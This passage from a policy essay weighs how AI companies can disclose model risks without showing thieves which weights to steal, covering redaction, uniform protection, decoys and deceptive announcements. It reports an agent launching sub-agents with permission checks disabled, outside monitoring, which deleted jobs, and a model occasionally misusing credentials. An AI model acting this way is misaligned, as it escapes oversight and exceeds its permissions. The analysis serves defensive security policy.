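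| EU Code | Summaries of the framework and of each model's report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Sensitive commercial information, and anything that would weaken the safeguards | The full framework and model reports; incident reports, within 5 days for a serious breach such as stolen weights |

SB 53 requires a company that redacts a published document to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the original for five years. Anthropic's own rule is similar, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to judge whether the redaction was justified.

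The California law requires a company to publish its risk assessments when it launches a model, by which time any customer can try the model. For models that stay inside the company, it instead sends summaries to the California Office of Emergency Services, and these are exempt from public records requests. The company's framework must explain in general terms how it protects unreleased weights, but the law doesn't require the company to announce that a particular unreleased model exists.

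That division is close to right for keeping information from thieves, because a spy learns most from a public statement when it concerns a model that nobody outside the company can use. Anthropic told the public about Model 2 under its own policy. A company that did only what SB 53 requires could have disclosed such a model's existence only to the Office of Emergency Services.

Reporting in confidence leaves officials to do the checking that the public would otherwise do, and the public can't see how well they do it. The office can pass the summaries on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but a critic who would have noticed a flaw in the reasoning never sees them. Employees at other companies can't use the summaries to check their own systems either.

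SB 53 is also weak on theft, because it counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a state copied a model and quietly used it for research, the company would probably not have to report the theft, even if it knew about it. The EU Code's rule is better suited to the problem. Without a duty to report thefts, officials would have no count of them to compare with the dates of announcements.

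### Officials as targets

Spies could steal confidential reports from the regulator that holds them. They might find recent summaries from all the leading developers there, which is more than they would learn by breaking into one company. That would help a state choose which company to attack, as well as which model to take.

Governments have lost more sensitive files than these. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, widely believed to have been working for China, had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Newsroom America's *Tech coalition urges urgent post-quantum encryption after NSA warning on AI-found weaknesses* (2026) describes a more recent breach, involving 125,000 files, in which hackers used AI to break into the system Canada uses to control arms exports. The hackers may have learned who makes what in the Canadian defence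 industry and who buys it. Experts thought the attack might have been reconnaissance, but there was no evidence that a foreign adversary was behind it, or even that the hackers had chosen that system deliberately.

A regulator can reduce the danger by collecting less. Inspectors could read the most sensitive parts at the company and take away only their conclusions, much as METR does. The summaries could describe risks without test scores, or refer to models by labels that change with each report. Each step makes the files less useful to a thief, but also to an official who wants to track a company's progress over several years.

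### Publishing the threat but not the response

Britain tells the public how likely a terrorist attack is without publishing the details of its precautions. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, part of the country's intelligence services, sets the threat level from international terrorism on a scale from "low" to "critical", and the government has published it since August 2006. "Substantial" means an attack is likely, and "severe" means it is highly likely. The government also sets response levels ("normal", "heightened" and "exceptional"), which guide how much protection particular sites get. It has published these names but not the measures behind them, so that terrorists do not learn what it knows and what it is doing in response.

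The threat level used to be secret. In May 2005 the Centre lowered it, six weeks before suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Parliament's intelligence committee investigated the attacks and called for a more open system, and the government began publishing the threat levels a few months later. People can now compare the official warning with what happens next, although they still can't tell whether the guards at a given station match the threat.

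An AI company that copied this would publish what its models could do and keep quiet about their defences. That would make a theft harder to plan but wouldn't hide which model to steal, because a statement that a certain model has dangerous abilities identifies the target. A British threat level doesn't name a target. It describes the terrorists, who already know their own intentions.

The company would come closer to the British system if it described the danger without identifying the model. It could disclose that at least one of its models, released or not, could help with a certain kind of weapon. This would warn lawmakers without showing spies which model to target. If the company had one obvious flagship, spies could easily guess which model it meant. The approach works better when several companies make the statement together.

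### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI did something like this on 5 December 2026, when they disclosed in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers had found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the models, identify the weak systems, or publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

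The two companies had to disclose that the weaknesses existed, because the remedy depends on millions of people outside them. Banks, website operators and software makers need to replace the affected methods with post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said the new standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. They also moved the change in their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

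The public can rarely do anything so definite in response to a warning that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The cryptography statement is therefore a better argument for disclosing flaws in things everyone uses than for disclosing which model found them.

The statement helped attackers a little, as would any warning specific enough for defenders to act on. Attackers now know there is something to find, and the advice to move to post-quantum standards suggests that it lies in the older methods those standards replace. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA had issued guidance three days earlier telling the operators of sensitive government systems to find and remove several encryption methods.

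Foreign intelligence services also learned that unreleased models at both companies could do work that codebreakers would prize, and that the companies had "tightened security around our most capable models". This was close to an activation announcement, but the companies did not name a model or a safeguard level. A state with a way into either company would have more reason to use it, but would not know which model had made the discovery. The missing dates would make the model harder to identify, because a spy who knew the day could check which models were running then.

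That state might not want the weights. A description of a mathematical weakness could fit in a short document, which could be stolen without moving terabytes past a company's limits on outbound data. The companies restricted access to the findings, and for preventing this kind of theft, that restriction may matter more than the security of the models.

Keeping the content secret also allowed rumours to spread. In November, Anthropic had shared a separate discovery with several cryptographers: a theoretical attack on lattice-based cryptography, which some of the new standards use. Before anyone published it, a website appeared for a Cryptography Incident Review Group, listing eminent names and promising a statement. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) describes how people took the group's existence as evidence of a catastrophe. The group's experts had come together to give calm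 advice, and they concluded that the attack did not threaten the standards in practice.

The official warnings about the other weaknesses two days later added to the confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. News outlets reported that the NSA had asked the companies to pause such research. The agency disputed this, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The joint statement was partly an attempt to calm people by telling them more.

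The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026) supports this kind of reticence within limits. She argues that discoveries that threaten systems in use call for careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time to respond. But she distinguishes careful disclosure from slowing research, and says nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or "a handful of AI laboratories". She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

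Her argument applies only partly to AI models. Other developers will probably reach the same abilities before long, so a company that hides what its model can do gains only a limited time. But a rival can't rediscover Anthropic's weights by reasoning alone, as it could a theorem. It has to train its own model or steal Anthropic's, and to steal one it needs to know which model to take.

### How silence can give a secret away

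The main objection to publishing less is that people notice. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and a colleague had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and he wanted to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response, and he also found that the leading American and British researchers on fission had stopped publishing about it.

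Flyorov concluded that the work had become secret because someone was trying to build a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one too. He was right about the Americans, whose physicists had begun voluntarily withholding papers on fission in 1940 to avoid helping Germany.

His letter probably mattered less than the story suggests. The historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* recounts that Soviet spies had been sending Moscow documents about British research on a uranium bomb since the autumn of 1941. A state with a good spy has little need to study what its target publishes, and the same is true when the target is an AI company. But Flyorov, a lieutenant who didn't know about the spies' documents, had inferred that bomb research was under way solely from the absence of papers in a library's journals.

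He could do so because physicists had published so much on fission before, including about a hundred papers in 1939 alone. If they had published little, a lack of papers in 1942 would have told him nothing. As it was, ordinary explanations were hard to believe. The war had taken many scientists away from their usual work, but that would have reduced the number of papers on most subjects, not made nearly everyone in such an exciting field stop publishing at about the same time.

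Silence is informative to the extent that a company is more likely to stay silent when it has something to hide. Suppose a company publishes the test score of its best internal model in 19 reports out of 20, but would always withhold the score of a decisive model. A missing score is then 20 times as likely for a decisive model as for any other, so it is a far stronger signal than the activation of ASL-3 was.

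Redaction can fail in the same way. Anthropic's policy would let it redact a Risk Report's answer on whether a model had crossed a threshold, if publishing the answer could lead to harm. But readers would see the redaction, and after several reports that answered "no", they would take it to mean "yes".

Flyorov learned that a secret existed, not how to build a bomb, so his story doesn't show that the American physicists should have kept publishing. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that was not pure enough and got a discouraging result. The German project came to rely on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's mistake contributed to that choice, but a paper by Fermi would have exposed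 the mistake.

A company can avoid sending the kind of signal Flyorov noticed by deciding early what it will never publish and keeping to that decision whatever happens. The US Navy has long refused to confirm or deny that any particular ship carries nuclear weapons. It gives the same answer about ships that carry none, because if it issued a denial whenever that was true, refusing to answer would amount to an admission.

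The Navy's rule led New Zealand to refuse a US request to receive the destroyer USS Buchanan in 1985. New Zealand had decided to keep nuclear weapons out of its ports and could not get an assurance that the ship carried none. An AI company that never discussed its internal models would face the same kind of distrust from anyone who wanted to check that it was keeping its promises.

The right time to adopt such a rule is when there is plainly nothing to hide, and for Anthropic that time may have passed. It has published how its best internal model compared with the models it sells and how far that model was from replacing its researchers. METR thinks it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. If Anthropic's next Risk Report left out those comparisons, an intelligence service would want to know why.

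## Giving every model the same protection, and using decoys

The US Navy conceals which ships carry nuclear weapons by giving the same answer about every ship. An AI company could similarly give every model the same protection and announce it, because the announcement would not single out one model. It could also upgrade its security on fixed dates, guard all its unreleased models more closely than the ones on sale, or plant decoy weights among the real ones.

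### Which Claude models had ASL-3

Anthropic came close to uniform protection without intending to. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the safety levels of the company's main models. By then, Anthropic had released six Claude models since Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and kept only one at ASL-2.

| Model, in order of release | Position in February 2026 | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Older model | ASL-3 under Anthropic's rule, though not on its list |
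| Sonnet 4.5 | Older model | ASL-3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Fast, less capable model | ASL-2 |
| Opus 4.5 | Older model | ASL-3 |
| Opus 4.6 | Most capable model | ASL-3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Cheaper, less capable than Opus 4.6 | ASL-3 |

Since launching Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 for any model that automated tests show has similar or greater general abilities. It reserves the expensive weapons-planning trial for weaker models whose level is in doubt. A new flagship gets ASL-3 automatically, so a state can't use the label to distinguish Opus 4.5 from Opus 4.6.

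The weapons tests don't reliably identify the best model either. On one virology exercise, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89, higher than the newer and generally stronger Opus 4.6. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76, just below the 0.80 threshold, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2, according to the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*.

Suppose a state knows that one of the six models is decisive and that the decisive one has ASL-3. The label reduces the candidates from six to five, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.25. In the worked example, the state that starts at 0.30 would raise its estimate to 0.35 and keep waiting. If Haiku 4.5 also had ASL-3, the estimate would stay at 0.30. Anthropic would therefore gain very little secrecy by raising Haiku 4.5 to ASL-3.

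Uniform protection would matter much more at the next upgrade, when one model might otherwise be the first to get a higher level. An attacker would then have months to act on the difference before other models reached the same level.

A company could also guard all its weights equally against theft and still vary its misuse filters from product to product, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos.

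### The costs of uniform protection

AI companies train many models that no state would want. Anthropic's February inventory groups its internal models into categories, partly because so many of them pose little risk. If researchers needed a second person's approval to open every small experiment, they would lose time protecting nearly worthless files. A workable rule would cover every new model above a certain size from a certain date. That is still a threshold, but if the company set it far below its best models, attackers would learn almost nothing from it about which model is decisive.

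Higher levels of security cost much more. RAND expects the two lowest levels of protection for a company's know-how to impose little burden, and the two highest to change how the organisation works. Measures at the top include shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. RAND expects protecting weights to disrupt daily work less. It also thinks a company can reasonably choose a higher level for its weights than for its know-how, which would make uniform protection of the weights more affordable.

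According to the October update of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) built prototypes of highly secure working environments and ran tasks in them to measure how much productivity it would lose. The update gives no figure for the loss. In May, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

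Staff can also weaken controls that apply to every model. In February, Anthropic reported that most users automatically approved code changes and simple commands from its coding agent. Human review of other commands seemed weak against even simple disguises, probably because reviewers almost never found anything malicious. Someone who had to approve every request for every model's weights might become careless in the same way.

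*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a more serious lapse. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to launch other agents with their permission checks turned off, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. The company found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs. The employee may not have been trying to evade anything, but old scripts and exceptions can leave gaps in a rule meant to cover every model.

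A company with a fixed number of security engineers would also have to spread them more thinly. In the worked example, a state attacks when p × s (the probability it assigns to the model being decisive, times its chance of stealing the model) is above 0.25. Suppose the company could cut s to 0.35 by concentrating its engineers on its best model, but only to 0.45 by protecting all models equally.

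A state that starts at 0.50 raises its estimate to 0.75 when it hears which model the company has singled out. Multiplied by a 35% chance of success, that gives 0.26, so the state attacks. Under equal protection, its estimate stays at 0.50 and its chance of success is 45%, which gives 0.23, so it waits. A state that starts at 0.60 attacks under either policy, and equal protection raises its chance of success from 35% to 45%. With these illustrative numbers, equal protection is better against an undecided state and worse against one that would attack anyway.

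### Upgrading by date instead of by model

The main security goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, "Leveling up across the board", is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027 to make the company's weights and training harder to attack. In October the company added goals for the physical security of its data centres and the security of its computing platforms. Because the main goal covers the whole company and has a date set in advance, meeting it would reveal nothing about any one model.

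Anthropic had been loosening the link between models and upgrades since 2024. Early versions of its policy defined safety levels by lists of controls. In October 2024, according to the current policy's changelog, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 requirements to specify results more than particular measures. In March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities do not naturally fall into discrete levels.

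In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic replaced its lists of controls for future levels, which it had found too rigid, with descriptions of the safety argument a developer should be able to make. Under the old system, activating ASL-4 could have signaled that Anthropic had a model that dramatically sped up AI research. Now the company can improve its security in many small steps, none of which has to coincide with a new model.

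The dates can still help an attacker. The *Roadmap* calls it plausible that Anthropic's systems could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research as soon as early 2027, several months before the main security goal is due. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by early 2027, but its examples do not include the main security goal. A patient state might see the first half of 2027 as a good time to use its access. Both dates are uncertain, but a company that wants its upgrade schedule to hide which models are worth stealing should finish the upgrades well before it expects to need them.

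Schedule changes can also be informative. On 5 May 2026, Anthropic postponed part of its research on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September so that the people involved could work on the company-wide improvements sooner. It did not describe its spring security drive in detail until 31 August, but an attentive reader could have noticed the shift in priorities nearly four months earlier, just after the announcement of Claude Mythos.

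### What Anthropic lost with fixed triggers

Under the old triggers, outsiders could check whether the company had the required protections in place when a model crossed a threshold. But Anthropic can't break a company-wide security goal by releasing a dangerous model too early. It describes the new goals as public targets against which it will grade itself, rather than hard commitments.

Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one. He finds some good details in the *Roadmap* but little that would bind a company that already cared about safety.

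Fixed triggers may have been less binding than they looked. Mowshowitz expects that if a leading company's model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He thinks companies should honour their thresholds even then, because the purpose of a commitment is to prevent such excuses. If he is right, much of what Anthropic gave up was a promise that people could not fully rely on.

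Two goals that Anthropic graded in October show how a goal's wording affects whether readers can check the result. For one, it had promised to develop an automated system for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The system was tested with eight questions on each of three generations of filters, and it beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. Readers can see what the test was and what would have counted as failure.

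The other goal concerned the prototypes of secure working environments. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old wording, shows that the project was supposed to simulate isolated networks and suitable physical security. Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal but admitted that it had not focused on the physical controls. Readers can compare the original goal with the reported result, but nobody outside the company decides whether the difference matters.

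The main security goal is even harder to check. Anthropic redacts parts of the *Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current defences, and shares the complete version with all full-time employees. If the redactions cover some of the planned improvements, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has completed most of them.

A company could recover some of the lost accountability by inviting an outside team to attack its systems before a fixed date and publish whether the systems met a stated standard. The public could then check the company's promise without the company naming a model. But a date doesn't stop the company from training a dangerous model before its security is ready, as a trigger was meant to do.

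An AI company could let a model's capabilities trigger stronger security without revealing which model triggered it, by finishing each upgrade early and applying it to all its models. Anthropic began preparing ASL-3 protections when its best model, Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them. If it had moved all its models to ASL-3 as soon as the protections were ready, it could have kept its promise about Opus 4 without giving that model a separate label.

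### Stronger security for unreleased models

Some writers want companies to concentrate on protecting models that the public can't use. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from 2025, argues that the theft of unreleased models would harm American interests most, because these models could help China build the next generation. It calls on US agencies to publish security guidelines for unreleased models and warn companies when foreign states are targeting them.

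*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 policy essay, sets out a more detailed scheme. A company would identify which of its internal models pose more risk than its best public one and, by default, protect them well enough to stop standard operations by leading cyber powers. These models might include versions that don't refuse requests, versions with extra training in hacking, and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave.

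Unlike a threshold, a default can protect a model before anyone has tested it. The essay points out that companies may never fully test internal variants they don't intend to release. Anthropic gives each variant the same safety level as the model it came from, so a version without refusals has the same level as the version on sale. Yet a thief would prefer the version without refusals, because it saves the work of removing them.

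The scheme could also show an intruder where to look. Suppose a company has 10 models on sale and 40 internal ones, and the decisive model is internal. If the company guards all 40 more closely, an intruder who can see the stronger protection narrows the search from 50 models to 40. If it guards only the four riskiest, and the decisive model is among them, the search narrows to four. Protecting every internal model therefore reveals less than the essay's selective version, but costs more.

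Even the selective version would include some natural decoys. One of the four might be a model that researchers had trained to underperform on purpose, to study how to detect this. It would need strong protection because it was dangerous, but it would disappoint a state that stole it.

If every unreleased model gets the default protection, attackers can infer from it only that the company has kept the model internal, which is fairly weak evidence that the model is valuable. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, as it does with its other leading models. But in February none of its purely internal models was more capable than Opus 4.6, and many did narrow jobs such as producing training data.

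The signal was stronger for Model 2, but Mowshowitz still saw several possible reasons for keeping it internal. It might be specialised for the company's own work or too dangerous to release, or releasing it might help rivals catch up. A state already knows that the best model may be one it can't buy, so it learns little from a default that covers every unreleased model.

The extra protection would end when a model went on sale, unless the company extended it to every cloud service that ran the model. So the default would protect most models only temporarily. It would give lasting protection to models like Model 2, which are easier to contain because they run in fewer places.

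Outsiders could check that the company had adopted the default, but not that the company followed it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends complete inventories of internal models and public milestones for better security. It cites as an example Anthropic's February inventory, which describes most internal models by category. This lets the public learn something about the models' risks without giving spies a list of targets.

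### Decoys for intruders

Giving every model the same protection hides the target among other real models, and a company could add fake ones as decoys. Companies encrypt valuable files, and encrypted weights look like random data, so a file of random data the size of a real model could serve as a decoy. A thief might discover the trick only after failing to decrypt the file. An old model under a new name would be more convincing, because it would run and give sensible answers.

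In the worked example, adding one decoy is enough to deter the attack. The state that raised its estimate to 0.56 after an announcement had a 0.5 chance of stealing the weights. The product was 0.28, so it attacked. If the company adds one perfect decoy and the state can take only one file, the chance of getting the real one falls to 0.25 and the product to 0.14, so the state waits. Even a state that was certain the model was decisive would gain nothing by attacking in this example.

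Real decoys are not perfect. If the intruder recognises the decoy with probability d and otherwise guesses, the chance of choosing the real file is

d + (1 − d) ÷ 2

The state still waits as long as d is below about 0.78. So a decoy could cancel the effect of the announcement even if the intruder usually saw through it. This assumes the state knows there may be decoys. If it doesn't, it will attack anyway, and the decoy can only waste the state's opportunity or set off an alarm.

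An intruder could try to take both files, but a cap on outbound data would slow the theft and give the company more time to notice. An intruder who could watch the network might also see that no server ever loaded the decoy.

Decoys therefore work best against an intruder who can reach the stored files but can't watch how staff use them. This kind of intruder also depends most on public announcements to know which model is valuable.

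Misleading internal names would hinder the same intruder. A public statement about Claude Opus is less useful to a thief if the model files are named after rivers. But staff might run an experiment on the wrong model, and an intruder who could read their messages would soon learn which model each name referred to. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. It designed the prototype to detect tampering, but a similar check could catch accidental mix-ups.

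A company can also put alarms on files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so an alarm should have few innocent explanations. By contrast, the automated monitor for Anthropic's coding agent flagged about 10,000 items a week in February. Software filtered these items, and a researcher then read summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

AI agents could make the alarms less reliable. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 very occasionally used login credentials in ways the user had not intended. An agent that explored too widely might open a trapped file and set off an alarm, which the company would want to know about. But if this happened every day, staff might start to ignore the alarms and miss a real intruder.

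### Deceiving the public

A company could also make deceptive announcements, for instance by declaring that an ordinary model had crossed a threshold. If it made such declarations as often about ordinary models as about decisive ones, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1 and spies could not use them to tell which models were decisive. Lawmakers and the public couldn't either, because they read the same announcements.

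Uniform protection also brings the ratio down to 1, without requiring a lie. If a company gives all its new models ASL-3 protection and says so, the statement is true and outsiders can hold the company to it. A false announcement that one model is dangerous may lead lawmakers to act on the wrong risk. Once someone exposes the lie, people will also doubt the company's true warnings, including any it gives in an emergency.

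The company would have to keep its internal decoys out of the records used to check its work. For example, false documents planted for intruders could have misled Mythos 5 when it checked Anthropic's draft Risk Report against internal records. An employee might also mistake a decoy for a dangerous model that the company was hiding.

A small group could keep a list of every decoy and show it to outside evaluators, who would need it to avoid reaching false conclusions. But the list would become a target, since a thief who had it could ignore the decoys.

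### Ranking the options

This ranking gives more weight to options that keep announcements true and checkable. It assumes that the company can afford them.

| Rank | Option | How much it hides | How much accountability it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same security for every new model | Much: the level no longer singles out a model | Much: outsiders know the rule and the date |
| 2 | Decoys inside the network | Some: they confuse intruders but leave public information unchanged | Much, if evaluators know which files are false |
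| 3 | Stronger security for all unreleased models | Some: it points to a group, not to one model | Some, with inspections |
| 4 | Company-wide upgrades by date | Much about the model, but less about when defences will be weak | Little, unless outsiders test the result |
| 5 | False announcements | Much, until someone exposes them | None |

A company could combine the first four. Decoys would be a useful addition to uniform protection because they work after an intruder has got in, when a public rule about safety levels no longer matters.

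None of these measures would have hidden Model 2, because Anthropic itself published how it compared with the models on sale.
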